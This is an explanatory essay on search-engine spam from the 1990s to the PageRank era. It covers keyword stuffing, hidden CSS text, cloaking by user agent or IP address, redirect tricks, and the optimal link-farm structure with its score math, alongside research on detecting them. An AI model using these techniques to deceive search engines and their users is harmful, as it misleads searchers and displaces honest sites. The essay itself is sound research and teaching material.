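# How websites manipulated search rankings with hidden text and link schemes, and what it shows about gaming a hidden score

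## What a search engine wants to rank and what it can measure

A web search engine takes a few words from a person and returns a list of web pages, with the highest-rated at the top. Search companies want the rating to reflect how useful each page is to that person. They cannot measure usefulness, so they compute the rating from things they can measure, chiefly the words on a page and the links that point to it. Site owners noticed this in the mid-1990s, and some began adding words and links to raise their pages' ratings without making the pages more useful. The search companies changed their formulas, penalized sites and kept the details secret, and the site owners adapted. This contest has run for about thirty years and has its own research field, adversarial information retrieval. In *Adversarial Web Search*, Castillo and Davison (2010) define the field as the ordinary work of finding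 and ranking documents in a collection that someone has partly manipulated.

### Crawl, index, rank

Google's guide for site owners divides a search engine's work into three stages, the first of which is crawling. Nobody keeps a central register of web pages, so search companies run programs called crawlers, which fetch the pages already on their list and follow the links on them to new pages. Site owners can also submit a list of pages, called a sitemap. Google's crawler renders each page much as a browser would and runs its scripts, because many sites use scripts to load their text.

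Next, during indexing, software analyzes the page's text and labels in its code, such as the title and the written descriptions attached to images. It groups pages with similar content, picks one to represent each group, and stores the results in a large database called the index. Google does not promise to crawl or index any given page, and some pages drop out at each stage.

In the last stage, ranking, the engine finds pages in its index that match a user's query and puts them in order. Google says it determines relevance using hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris than in Hong Kong. Google also says it doesn't accept payment to rank pages higher. It sells advertisements separately.

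Good ranking is harder to define than good crawling or indexing. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) describes the goal as identifying all the pages relevant to a query and presenting some of the most important ones. Search engines can't measure relevance or importance directly. According to the paper, they estimate relevance from the similarity between the text of the query and the text of the page, and importance from links, on the reasoning that a page many others link to is probably worth seeing. PageRank, the formula on which Google's founders built their engine in 1998, is the best-known way of scoring links. The engine then combines the two estimates into a single score and orders the pages by it.

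A search engine can't measure usefulness directly, because usefulness depends on who is asking, what that person already knows, and whether the page is accurate. Two pages of medical advice, one sound and one dangerous, can contain nearly the same words. The engine has to rank them before the searcher reads either one, and the searcher may never learn which was sound. Search companies have since started using records of what users do with the results, which are a closer measure of usefulness, but Castillo and Davison point out that spammers can pose as ordinary users too.

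A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. Proxies can work very well. For decades before the web, information retrieval researchers matched queries to documents in curated collections, such as those of libraries, where authors had little to gain by stuffing their texts with likely search terms. On the web, anyone can publish anything, and a high ranking is worth money.

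### What a high position is worth, and to whom

Searchers want an answer with as little reading as possible. The search company wants them to come back, since advertisers pay it for clicks. Spam damages the company's reputation and raises its costs, because it has to download, store and process pages that nobody needs. Honest site owners want visitors who will find the site useful, and would gladly compete on merit if their competitors did the same. Spammers want visitors even if the page is of no use to them. Most spammers do it for money, but a few have political aims. Around the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers coordinated their links so that a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's home page first.

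A high ranking is worth money because people click the top results far more often than those below. *Over 25% of People Click the First Google Search Result*, in Search Engine Journal, reports click-through rates that the search-data company Sistrix measured around 2020 across more than 80 million keywords. The first unpaid result averaged 28.5%, the second 15%, the third 11% and the tenth 2.5%. The first result got more than eleven times as many clicks as the tenth, and few searchers reached the second page.

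That curve now overstates clicks on a growing share of searches, because Google puts an AI Overview, an answer written by a language model, above the list. Advanced Web Ranking's *Google Organic CTR Study*, which uses click records from Google's Search Console and covers millions of US results pages, finds that the first result typically loses about half its clicks when an Overview appears, and that the loss extends well past third place. Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026) puts the loss for top-ranking pages at 58%, based on 300,000 keywords compared between December 2023 and December 2025. Both companies sell tools to people who worry about rankings, and neither comparison can fully separate the effect of the Overview from other differences between the queries or the years. TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026* reports a randomized experiment, which can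 isolate that effect. The researchers, Agarwal and Sen, assigned 1,065 Americans to see or not see Overviews for two weeks. Where Overviews appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 38%, and the share of searches that ended without any click rose from 54% to 72%. On such searches, a top place seems to bring about half to two-thirds of the visits it used to.

Each visit earns a spammer very little. Castillo and Davison cite estimates by Singhal of what a typical spammer expected to receive in 2005: a few dollars per sale for sending a customer to Amazon or eBay, around $6 per sale of Viagra, and $20 to $40 per new member of a pornographic site. If people type a query 100,000 times a month and one visitor in a thousand buys Viagra, then on the Sistrix curve the first result earns about $171 a month and the tenth earns $15. That is too little to live on, so a spammer needs millions of page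 views and gets them by targeting many queries at once, using software that can generate pages by the million.

Advertisers on the same results page pay for every click, so they lose money on visitors who were looking for something else and do best to bid on words that describe what they sell. Spammers in the unpaid list lack this reason for restraint, because a misled visitor costs them almost nothing. Castillo and Davison therefore call paid search fairly self-regulating and say that the unpaid side does not regulate itself at all.

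### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of what happens to a proxy under this sort of pressure comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Charles Goodhart, an economist and adviser to the Bank of England, called the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1975; reprinted 1984). He first presented the paper at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, where he suggested that a regularity statisticians have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He described this as a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

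Goodhart had a specific mechanism in mind. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge scientist who compiled a short history of the law, explains that financial institutions can easily create new types of assets. If the authorities restrict the assets they count as money, banks can offer others they don't count, and the counted quantity stops tracking what it used to. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the law concerns real regularities, not spurious correlations, but that these regularities depend heavily on the institutions in force when the statisticians gathered their data.

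The best-known wording of the law came two decades later, from outside economics. In *'Improving ratings'*, a paper about the audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, had already stated it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". McIntyre credits Strathern with the restatement and says she followed Hoskin's lead.

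Goodhart's sentence is a better guide to search than the slogan. He wrote "will tend to", which allows for a proxy that decays slowly or only in part, whereas in the slogan, the measure simply fails. He was also writing about a relationship between two things, which is what search engines relied on. Pages that contained the words of a query were usually about the query, until people began adding the words because engines counted them. In Goodhart's case, the British authorities were trying to control the quantity they watched, but search companies didn't want more keywords on the web. They used keywords to rank pages, and site owners made them a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four kinds, based on how a metric goes wrong under heavy use.

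### Responses to a hidden score

The British authorities announced their 1971 policy and described it in several papers, so banks knew what they had to get around. Site owners instead face an opaque objective, a scoring rule that they know exists but whose formula they cannot see. Google's guide mentions hundreds of factors but names only a handful and gives no weights. Castillo and Davison conclude that a spammer who does not know which features count does best to game any signal that might count.

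Suppose a shop that sells camera lenses wants to rank higher. It can improve its page, for example by adding a clear title and listing stock and prices in plain text. Its score may then rise because the page has become more useful, which is what search companies want. It can also game the score by repeating "cheap Nikon lens" forty times or setting up fifty empty sites that link to the shop. If that works, the score rises but the page is no better. Or it can deceive the reader, so that someone who clicks on a result about lenses lands on a page of advertisements or on malware.

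Gaming a search engine is different from deceiving its users, though people often confuse the two and many spammers do both. If fifty fake sites link to an excellent lens shop, they mislead the search engine but don't harm the customer who ends up there, except that a better shop may have lost its place. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina make a related distinction between boosting techniques, which raise a page's score, and hiding techniques, which don't affect the score but keep human visitors from seeing the boosting. For similar reasons, Castillo and Davison insist that spam and quality are separate dimensions, even if bad pages and spam usually go together. Their example of a good site caught spamming is bmw.de, the carmaker's German site, which Google temporarily removed from its index in 2006.

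### Where optimization ends and spam begins

Search engine optimization (SEO) is any work people do to make pages rank better, including legitimate improvements. Search spam, also called web spam or spamdexing, is anything people do to a page, site or link mainly to make a search engine rank it higher than its usefulness warrants. Hardly anyone disputes that spam differs from legitimate optimization, but particular cases are harder to classify, and the answer can depend on who is judging.

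Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spam as any action meant to raise a page's rank without improving its true value. By that standard, they concluded that most professional optimizers in 2005 were spammers, though they granted that some helped authors write well-structured pages. Some optimizers used a narrower definition, which counted only targeting queries unrelated to the page's topic as spam. They therefore considered it "ethical" to amass links to a lens shop to reach people searching for lenses.

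In 2001, Perkins proposed an earlier test, quoted by Castillo and Davison, that was meant to avoid value judgments. It allows "anything that would still be done if search engines did not exist", as well as anything a search engine has permitted in writing. The first criterion is simple but much too strict, since nobody would write a sitemap without search engines. The second allows sitemaps, but it leaves the final decision to the search company.

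In practice, search companies decide what counts as spam, because they can demote a site or drop it from the index. They have not always made clear where spam begins. Castillo and Davison found in 2010 that the companies' public definitions of spam were terse and overlapped only moderately, and that outsiders did not know in detail the guidelines the companies' human reviewers used. All the search engines also seemed to tolerate some optimization. Google goes further, with a guide meant to help site owners optimize how their sites appear in its results.

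A better-worded definition of spam would not settle the matter, because every definition based on "true value" or usefulness depends on something nobody can measure. If a search company could measure it, the company would rank pages by it and have little spam to define. Those who enforce the rules therefore rely on intent, which they have to guess, or on lists of forbidden techniques, which go out of date. Many ordinary changes are both helpful and self-serving. An owner who rewrites a page title in the words that searchers type makes the page easier to find and understand, but also deliberately raises its score. For people hiring an optimizer, Castillo and Davison repeat warning signs from Moran and Hunt: a guarantee of top rankings, hardly any proposed changes to the pages themselves, and a suggestion to have the server treat crawlers differently from people.

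### The periods of the contest

The main episodes overlap in time.

- **From the mid-1990s** engines ranked mostly by the words on a page, and spammers supplied words, often where no visitor would see them.
- **1998 to 2007:** Google made links central to ranking with PageRank, and spammers built networks of pages to produce links.
- **2000 to 2016:** Google showed the public a version of each page's PageRank score, and a trade in links grew up around it.
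- **2003 to 2026:** search companies changed their ranking rules and penalized sites, sometimes very large ones. Between 2004 and 2008 researchers worked out many of the methods for detecting spam automatically.
- **2023 to 2026:** language models began to write answers from the pages that search engines retrieve, and site owners began trying to influence what those answers say.

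## Hidden text, keyword stuffing and cloaking, from the mid-1990s

Before Google, the large search engines ranked pages mostly by their words. Stanley's 1997 article *Keyword Spamming* explained that engines such as Excite and AltaVista checked how many times the searcher's word appeared on a page and where. The companies did not publish their formulas, but Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that search engines used versions of tf-idf, a measure from information retrieval. The way tf-idf is calculated explains most of the early tricks.

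### Scoring a page by its words

Tf-idf multiplies two numbers. Term frequency (tf) is how often a word occurs on the page. Inverse document frequency (idf) is high for words that few pages contain. If an index holds N pages and n of them contain the word, then:

score of the page for that word = tf × log(N / n)

For a query of several words, the engine adds up the scores. The word "the" occurs on nearly every English page, so N / n is close to 1, the logarithm is close to 0, and the word adds almost nothing to the total. In a paper on the theory behind idf, Robertson credits the measure to Karen Spärck Jones, whose original version used whole numbers that approximated the logarithm.

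Suppose the camera shop's page contains "lens" twice, and one in every thousand pages in the index contains the word. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the page scores 2 × 6.9, or 13.8. If the owner pastes in "lens" another 38 times, the count rises to 40 and the score to 276, twenty times as high, though the page is no better. Some versions divide the count by the number of words on the page, but on a page that started with 300 words, the pasting would still multiply the score by almost 18.

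The usual remedy is to damp the count with a logarithm. *Sublinear tf scaling* (2008), a section of a Cambridge University Press textbook, explains that twenty occurrences of a word are unlikely to be twenty times as significant as one. If the engine uses 1 + ln(tf) instead of the raw count, tf, two occurrences count as 1.69 and forty as 4.69, so the same pasting multiplies the score by only about 2.8.

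Damping reduces the gain from repeating a word, but not the gain from adding a new one. The fortieth "lens" adds 0.025 to the damped count, while the first "tripod" adds 1 to the count for that word and lets the page compete for new queries. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina make the same distinction between spammers who repeat a few words to rank very high for one query and those who dump in thousands of unrelated words to rank at least somewhere for many. Dumping works best on rare queries, where so few pages compete that even a weak match ranks near the top.

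Spammers can do little about idf, which depends on everyone else's pages. But as Castillo and Davison point out, a page's author completely controls how often each word occurs on it. Basic tf-idf also ignores word order, so a sentence and a shuffled list of the same words get the same score.

### Keyword stuffing

Keyword stuffing means filling a page with search terms to raise their counts. In its simplest form, the repeated terms are visible to visitors as well as the crawler, as on a page that shows "cheap Nikon lens" forty times. Scoring pages by word counts relied on the assumption that people repeat a word because they are writing about the thing it names, which was reasonable for a library's collection.

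By 1997, according to Stanley, some engines had begun to ignore words that appeared more than six or seven times in a row, and Lycos had started to give lower priority to pages with long strings of repeated words. Page authors could get past the limit without changing the word counts or the score by alternating their keywords, so that "London London London hotels hotels hotels" became "London hotels London hotels London hotels".

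Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe two more elaborate techniques that later spammers used. In weaving, a spammer copies a real text, such as a news article, and inserts search terms at random to evade filters that check for plain repetition. In phrase stitching, a spammer joins sentences from different sources to produce new pages quickly. A person would recognize either result as nonsense within a line or two.

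### The keywords meta tag

Web pages can carry labels in their code that browsers don't display. One of them, the keywords meta tag, lets an author list the search terms that should bring up the page. According to *Death Of A Meta Tag* (2002), an article by Danny Sullivan, editor of the trade journal Search Engine Watch, Infoseek and AltaVista supported the tag by early 1996. Inktomi's HotBot followed in mid-1996 and Lycos in mid-1997, bringing the total to four of the seven major crawler-based engines.

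The crawler read the list, but visitors saw it only if they opened the page's source code. The tag was useful only if authors described their pages honestly, which they had no particular reason to do. Stanley's main example is the website of Heaven's Gate, the San Diego cult whose members killed themselves in March 1997. Its tag repeated "ufo", "space alien", "extraterrestrial", "second coming" and eight other terms, most of them six times. That would have stayed just within a limit of six or seven repeats, though this may be a coincidence. Other authors filled their tags with unrelated sexual terms because so many people searched for them.

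Some search engines were easier to manipulate with keyword tags than others. In a 1990s mailing-list thread called *More ways to spam search engines?*, someone checked a site's claim that it ranked first on AltaVista for "URL Announcements", ahead of more than 100,000 others. The claim was true, and the site's code was full of keyword and description tags. The same site ranked 15th on WebCrawler and didn't appear in Infoseek's results.

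Search engines dropped the meta keywords tag one by one. Lycos stopped supporting it in 1998. Dyer (2002), in *Meta Keywords Tag*, a note to a web developers' list, reported that AltaVista had recently done the same, which left only Inktomi among the major engines. That month Sullivan called the tag "dead, dead, dead" in an article that also ran as ClickZ's *Death of a Meta Tag*. But Search Engine Watch's *this breaking news just in the meta keywords tag is still dead* (2009) reports that Yahoo kept supporting the tag after Inktomi, and said in October 2009 that it had stopped some months before.

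Google never used the keywords tag for web ranking, but site owners went on worrying about it. Google (2009) published a post to reassure them that it ignored the tag, using the imaginary example of a company whose name a competitor had put in his own keywords tag.

Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to the META Tag?* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow's explanation for failures of this kind: "People lie." He added that metadata exists in a competitive world where sellers, cranks and artists all want attention. But dropping the tag also meant that honest authors who had filled in their tags carefully lost a way to describe pages with little informative text.

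### Text that visitors could not see

When an engine ignored the tag, spammers could put the words in the body of the page instead, but visitors would see them there, so spammers hid them. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call repeating the words "boosting" and making them invisible "hiding." Hiding also makes the spam harder to notice for editors at the search companies, who also view pages in a browser.

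The simplest method was to make text the same color as the background. The Heaven's Gate page had a large block of black text on a black background near the bottom. The crawler indexed every word, though visitors saw only blank space. Search engines scored pages as if visitors would read all the text in the code.

Websites also exploited the same assumption with very small type. *Take My Site, Please* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) described text so tiny that it appeared on screen as thin lines. One pornographic site used it to list the names of 400 female celebrities, including Audrey Hepburn and Monica Lewinsky. The skater Nancy Kerrigan sued the owners of another such site for using her name. Some spammers put an entire invisible dictionary into a page's code so that the page would match any query, which Edgar Whipple, a technical director at AltaVista, considered one of the worst abuses.

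Style sheets, the separate instructions that tell a browser how to lay out a page, gave spammers more ways to hide text. They could place a paragraph far outside the visible window, set its type size to zero, or make it fully transparent. They could also use a script to hide text once the page had loaded, or put links behind a transparent image one pixel wide. In each case, the crawler collected ordinary words or links from the code, but the visitor saw no sign of them.

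Hidden text sometimes led searchers to useful pages. The Los Angeles Times describes how D.R. Peck built a directory of all 3,800 auto repair shops in San Diego County but could not find it among the top 100 results for "San Diego", "auto" and "repair". Newspapers and tourist sites outranked it. Peck studied how the engines scored pages, added dozens of invisible keywords and rearranged his text. His directory then consistently ranked first, and a searcher who needed a mechanic was probably better off. Whether this counts as search spam depends on how high one thinks the directory deserved to rank, and the engines had plainly ranked it too low.

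### Doorway pages, cloaking and redirects

Hidden text still had to be on the same page that visitors saw. Spammers got more freedom by serving the crawler a different page.

Site owners write doorway pages to rank for particular keywords and use them only to send visitors to other pages. *Spam*, another section of the Cambridge textbook, describes the usual arrangement, in which the crawler finds carefully chosen text and metadata, but a visitor who clicks on the result lands on a more commercial page. The engine's score is misleading because the searcher ends up on a different page from the one it scored. The German BMW pages that Google penalized in 2006 were doorway pages.

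Cloaking serves two different pages from a single web address. Every request for a page comes from a numbered network address, its IP address, and normally carries a label called a user agent that names the program making the request. A browser's user agent might name Internet Explorer, while a search company's crawler gives its own name, partly so that site owners can control its access. A spammer's server can check this label, or compare the IP address with a list of addresses that search companies are known to use. It then sends crawlers a page packed with keywords and sends everyone else the page the spammer wants people to see. The scorer's error is more basic than with hidden text, because the words it counts aren't in the visitor's copy at all.

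Whipple called the practice "spoon-feeding" and told the Los Angeles Times that AltaVista took a long time to work out what was going on. The engines responded by disguising their crawlers as ordinary users. But when it emerged in 1998 that the insurance company State Farm was spoon-feeding pages to the engines with Peck's help, most of them decided to allow it. Most search companies said they had no problem with such methods as long as what they indexed was related to the actual page. Kris Carpenter, who ran search products at Excite@Home, said the company saw optimizers as "both outlaws and partners", and that dealing with spamdexing had become the most time-consuming activity in its business.

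A redirect sends the visitor's browser from the page the crawler indexed to another address, often before the visitor has seen anything. The simplest method is a refresh tag set to zero seconds. Search engines can easily detect that tag, so more careful spammers used scripts, which crawlers of the time did not run. The engines had assumed that a page's text stays on the screen after it loads.

Castillo and Davison describe an odder version, which optimizers called the 302 attack after the code servers send for a temporary redirect. The spammer's server answered the crawler with a 302 pointing to a reputable page. Until about 2005, search engines treated the two addresses as copies of one page and arbitrarily picked one to show in the results. If the engine picked the spammer's, people looking for the reputable page clicked through to the spammer's server, which sent them spam instead of the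 redirect.

### How search engines detect hidden text and cloaking

A search engine can find hidden text by rendering the page as a browser would, then comparing each word's color with its background, measuring the type size, and checking whether the word falls inside the window. This takes far more computing than reading the code. Castillo and Davison noted in 2010 that crawlers typically did not render pages and that most engines did not run every script, because of the computing required. Google's crawler now renders pages and runs scripts.

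Rendering doesn't help against cloaking, because the server sends the crawler a different page from the one it sends browsers. A search engine can fetch the page twice, once as a crawler and once as a browser, and compare the results. But many legitimate pages also differ between visits, because they rotate advertisements, update headlines or print the time.

Wu and Davison (2005), in *Cloaking and Redirection*, looked for cloaking by fetching each page four times, changing the user agent to pose as a crawler, a browser, a crawler again and a browser again. They marked a page as suspect if the crawler's copy differed more from the browser's copy than from the other crawler copy, counting each distinct word once. This produced 23,475 suspects among 250,000 pages drawn from the neighborhood of the top results for 412 queries. They sorted the suspects into ten groups by the size of the difference,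 checked thirty pages from each by hand, and estimated that about 7,800 pages, or 3% of the set, sent crawlers something different from what they sent browsers.

Their other set consisted of 47,170 pages from Google's top 200 results for 257 popular queries. Here they counted the words that appeared in both crawler copies and neither browser copy, or the other way round, and flagged a page if there were more than eight. This flagged 4,083 pages, about 9%. They examined 100 of these and judged 33 manipulative and 35 acceptable, but could not decide about the other 32. This suggests that about 3% of the popular results used cloaking to manipulate rankings, or between 5% and 6% if all the undecided pages did too.

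Most of the acceptable cases were routine. Some servers left advertisements or navigation links out of the crawler's copy. Others added a tracking code to the links in each visitor's copy but not the crawler's, because a new code at every crawl would have made the page look changed. Wu and Davison called any consistent difference between the two versions syntactic cloaking, and reserved semantic cloaking for deceptive differences likely to affect the page's ranking.

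They also found that about 4,200 of the 250,000 pages in the larger set had a refresh tag that pointed to a different address, and more than half of those redirected visitors immediately. Over half of the redirects they could trace stayed within the same site, so an instant redirect was weak evidence of spam by itself.

Fetching four copies of every page is too much for a search engine that indexes billions, so Wu and Davison (2006), in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, split the work into two steps. They first compared one copy sent to a crawler with one sent to a browser, and kept a page only if the crawler's copy contained more than three words missing from the browser's. They then fetched two more copies of each remaining page and computed 162 features from the four, such as the number of links and whether both versions used the same style sheet. A support vector machine, a program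 that learns from labeled examples to separate two classes, used these features to classify the remaining pages as deceptive or not. Wu and Davison trained and tested it on 1,285 pages that they had labeled by hand. On average, 93% of the pages it flagged used semantic cloaking (its precision), and it found 85% of the pages that did (its recall). A longer list of keywords in the crawler's copy was among the strongest signs of deception.

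They then applied the method to 4.38 million pages listed in the Open Directory Project, a web directory maintained by human editors. The filter left 364,993, of which the classifier flagged 46,806. After correcting for its errors, Wu and Davison estimated that 51,786 pages, a little over 1% of the directory, used semantic cloaking. The correction rests on a hand check of 400 pages, only 52 of which were cloaked, so the estimate could easily be off by ten thousand in either direction. It also leaves out servers that recognized crawlers by IP address, because the requests came from a university and not from Google, so the true number was probably higher. Editors could easily have accepted these pages, because cloaking shows human visitors a presentable page.

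Wu and Davison published the features their method used and thought it would still work "as long as the spammers are ambitious". To get past the filter, a spammer could add at most three extra words for the crawler, which would hardly be worth the trouble. Cloaking by IP address is harder to deal with. According to Castillo and Davison, there is folklore among optimizers that spammers trade lists of the search companies' addresses, so a company has to vary the addresses it tests from. A crawler that poses as a browser also breaks the accepted rules of conduct for crawlers. Najork proposed an alternative in a patent application: a browser toolbar that sends the search engine a fingerprint of the page each user received. Pages that change from one visit to the next are still a problem for this approach.

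### Why search companies can't simply ban hidden text

Much of the hidden text on the web is there for good reasons. A shop may put delivery terms under a tab, and a slideshow hides all its captions but one. Designers often add off-screen text for blind visitors, who use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud. These uses rely on the same style-sheet instructions that spammers use to hide keywords, so a search engine that penalized all hidden text would also penalize sites that use it to keep their pages tidy or accessible.

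In late 2026, Google's spam policy page banned hidden text only if it was placed "solely to manipulate search engines" and not for people to view easily. The page allowed tabs, sliders, tooltips and screen-reader text. Its rule on cloaking also depended on intent, and exempted paywalls if Google's crawler could access the same content as a subscriber.

The page's examples of abuse are white text on a white background, text behind an image, text that a style sheet positions off-screen, text with a font size or opacity of zero, and a link attached to a single small character, such as a hyphen in the middle of a paragraph. Most of these would have been familiar to a spammer of the 1990s. Some people now aim hidden text at language models instead of search engines.

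## PageRank and the link farms built to raise it, 1998–2007

Site owners control every word on their own pages but have much less control over other people's links. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, two doctoral students at Stanford, built Google around that difference. Brin and Page (1998), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, complained that one of the most popular search engines returned a joke of the day from April 1997 as its top result for "Bill Clinton", and that most of the large engines returned nothing from the White House's own site.

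### Why links looked harder to fake than words

The idea for PageRank came from academic citations. Scholars treat a paper that many others cite as probably important, and a link to a web page looks much like a citation. In *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, a Stanford report dated 29 January 1998, Page, Brin and colleagues counted 62,804 links to Netscape's home page in their database, while most pages had only a few. But they didn't think counting links was enough. Reviewers check academic papers before publication, but anyone can put up a web page for almost nothing, and a simple program can produce huge numbers of pages that all link to the same one.

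PageRank weights each link by the importance of the page it comes from. A link from the home page of Yahoo, a web directory maintained by human editors, counted for more than many links from obscure pages. Brin and Page reasoned that Yahoo would probably not link to a poor or broken page. A spammer could still create a thousand pages, but if no important page linked to them, their own links should have carried very little weight.

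Google also used anchor text, the clickable words of a link, to describe the linked page. Most search engines associated those words only with the page they appeared on. Brin and Page argued that other people often describe a page more accurately than its author does, and they indexed 259 million anchors from a crawl of 24 million pages. Anchor text alone was enough to rank the White House's home page first for "bill clinton", although Google had never fetched the page. But whoever places a link also chooses its words, which allowed bloggers to attach "miserable failure" to George W. Bush. *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail, 2011) notes that some similar campaigns succeeded with as few as 25 links.

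A link-based score is hard to fake only if it depends on links that other people make. HITS, a rival method that Jon Kleinberg developed at about the same time, also gave pages credit for linking to good pages. Authors control their outgoing links, so a spammer could create highly rated "hubs" by linking to famous sites, then link from the hubs to his own pages. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) cites a report that spam had made HITS unusable by 2007.

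### How PageRank works

Brin and Page imagined a "random surfer" who starts on a random page and keeps clicking links at random, never pressing the back button. Sometimes the surfer gets bored and jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the probability of finding the surfer there after a long time.

At each step the surfer follows a link with probability c, the damping factor, and jumps with probability 1 − c. Brin and Page usually set c at 0.85, so the surfer follows between five and six links on average before jumping. They describe the damping factor as the chance that the surfer gets bored, but in their formula it is the chance that the surfer follows another link. The value has no deep justification. Boldi, Santini and Vigna, in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*, call the choice "eminently empirical" and observe that most people kept the original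 0.85.

Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. If the web has N pages, then:

PageRank of a page = c × (the sum, over all pages linking to it, of their PageRank ÷ their number of links) + (1 − c)/N

Mathematicians write the same thing for all pages at once as

p = cT′p + (1 − c)/N

Here p is the list of page scores, and T′ is a table with one row and one column for every page. If page j links to page i, the entry in row i and column j is 1 divided by the number of links on page j. Otherwise it is zero. The random jumps add the final term, (1 − c)/N, to every page's score.

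The definition is circular, since every score depends on other scores, but a computer can solve it by repetition. It starts every page with the same score, applies the formula, and then reapplies it to the results until the scores barely change. Page and colleagues needed about 52 rounds for 322 million links.

Suppose the web consists of a photography magazine, a guide to lenses, and the camera shop. The magazine links to the guide and the shop, the guide links to the shop, and the shop links to the magazine. With c = 0.85 and N = 3, the random jumps give each page 0.15/3, or 0.05, and the scores have to satisfy three equations:

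magazine = 0.05 + 0.85 × shop

guide = 0.05 + 0.85 × (magazine ÷ 2)

shop = 0.05 + 0.85 × (magazine ÷ 2 + guide)

The solution is 0.388 for the magazine, 0.215 for the guide and 0.397 for the shop. The magazine and the guide have one incoming link each, yet the magazine scores nearly twice as high. The shop, which has the highest score, links only to the magazine, whereas the guide receives only half of the score that the magazine passes on.

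Without the random jumps, two pages that linked only to each other would trap any surfer who reached them and gradually take score from the rest of the web. But the jumps also give every page a small score that link farms depend on, 0.15/N at the usual setting, regardless of who made the page or whether anyone links to it.

### What Google's founders expected in 1998

Page and colleagues wrote that sites compete for profit and adapt to whatever search engines reward, so any method that "counts replicable features of web pages is prone to manipulation". A replicable feature is one that a spammer can copy with little effort. Keywords are the obvious example, but a new page with a link on it is also replicable.

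"The PageRank Citation Ranking: Bringing Order to the Web" described personalized PageRank as "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests". In this version, an imagined surfer who gets bored of following links always returns to one chosen page, or a chosen few, instead of jumping anywhere on the web. The paper reports tests using Netscape's home page and the home page of the computer scientist John McCarthy. It argued that to score well, a page would need a link from an important page or links from a lot of unimportant ones. The worst manipulation it foresaw was people buying advertisements on important sites for the links, which seemed "well under control since it costs money". Brin and Page's "The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine" also made its strongest claim about the personalized version, saying it could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately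 mislead the system".

Most of the experiments in "The PageRank Citation Ranking: Bringing Order to the Web" used the uniform version of PageRank, in which the random surfer can jump to any page. The paper calls this version democratic because it values all pages "simply because they exist", but does not call it immune to manipulation. It reports that some pages with many related links scored far too high, including copyright warnings, disclaimers and mailing list archives, whose pages link heavily to one another. The archives acted as link farms, although nobody had built them to fool a search engine. The problem disappeared when the surfer returned only to Netscape's home page or John McCarthy's.

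In their January 1998 report, Page and colleagues also suggested a compromise in which the surfer restarts from the main page of any web server. They conceded that someone could manipulate this by creating many servers that all pointed at one site, which is a link farm. Each server would even have been worth more to the spammer than an ordinary page is under the uniform version, because the random jumps would be shared among fewer pages.

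"The PageRank Citation Ranking" (1998) suggested that cost would keep bought links under control. A market in links grew up within a few years anyway, and link farms could raise a page's rank without buying links.

### How a link farm raises a page's score

A link farm is a group of pages that one person or organization controls and links together to raise the PageRank of a target page. The other pages, called boosting pages, exist only to pass PageRank to the target. *Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) worked out which farm structure raises the target's PageRank the most.

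Suppose the camera shop's owner sets up k boosting pages, each with a single link, to the shop's page. The shop's page links back to all of them and to nothing else. A few outside pages may also link to the shop, and λ (lambda) stands for the PageRank that arrives through those links, before damping. If the shop's score is p₀, each boosting page has two sources of score:

boosting page = c × p₀/k + (1 − c)/N

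All k of them together therefore hold c × p₀ + k(1 − c)/N. They pass this on to the shop, multiplied by c, and the shop adds what comes in from outside and its own allowance from the random jumps:

p₀ = cλ + c × [c × p₀ + k(1 − c)/N] + (1 − c)/N

Collecting the terms in p₀ on one side gives Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's result:

p₀ = [cλ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N] / (1 − c²)

If c is 0.85 and the farm has 1,000 boosting pages and no links from outside it, the shop scores about 460/N. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/N, so the farm multiplies the shop's score by about 3,000.

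The shop's links back to the boosting pages multiply its score by 3.6. If the shop's page had no outgoing links, it would score only about 128/N. A surfer who clicks from the shop's page to a boosting page can only click back to the shop. The chance of making both clicks without getting bored is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, and the surfer may then make the same trip again. These repeated visits produce the factor of 3.6, which is 1/(1 − c²) with c = 0.85.

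The average page scores 1/N if no score leaks away, so the shop's page, at 460/N, scores 460 times the average. Page and colleagues published a list of the highest scores on the web in July 1996, on a scale where the average is 1. Oracle's home page, in fifteenth place, scored 3,588, Yahoo's scored 6,562, and the top page, for downloading Netscape's browser, scored 11,589. By the formula, a spammer would have needed about 7,800 boosting pages to match Oracle's score and about 25,000 to match Netscape's. A program could easily generate 25,000 pages, but the spammer would also have had to get the crawler to fetch them all.

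Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that a target's score reaches its maximum only under four conditions:

- Every boosting page links to the target and nowhere else, because any other link would divert part of its score.
- The boosting pages do not link to each other, for the same reason.
- The target links only to boosting pages. It can link to all of them or just one, since the surfer comes straight back either way.
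- All links from outside point at the target, because score that arrives at a boosting page loses 15% on the way.

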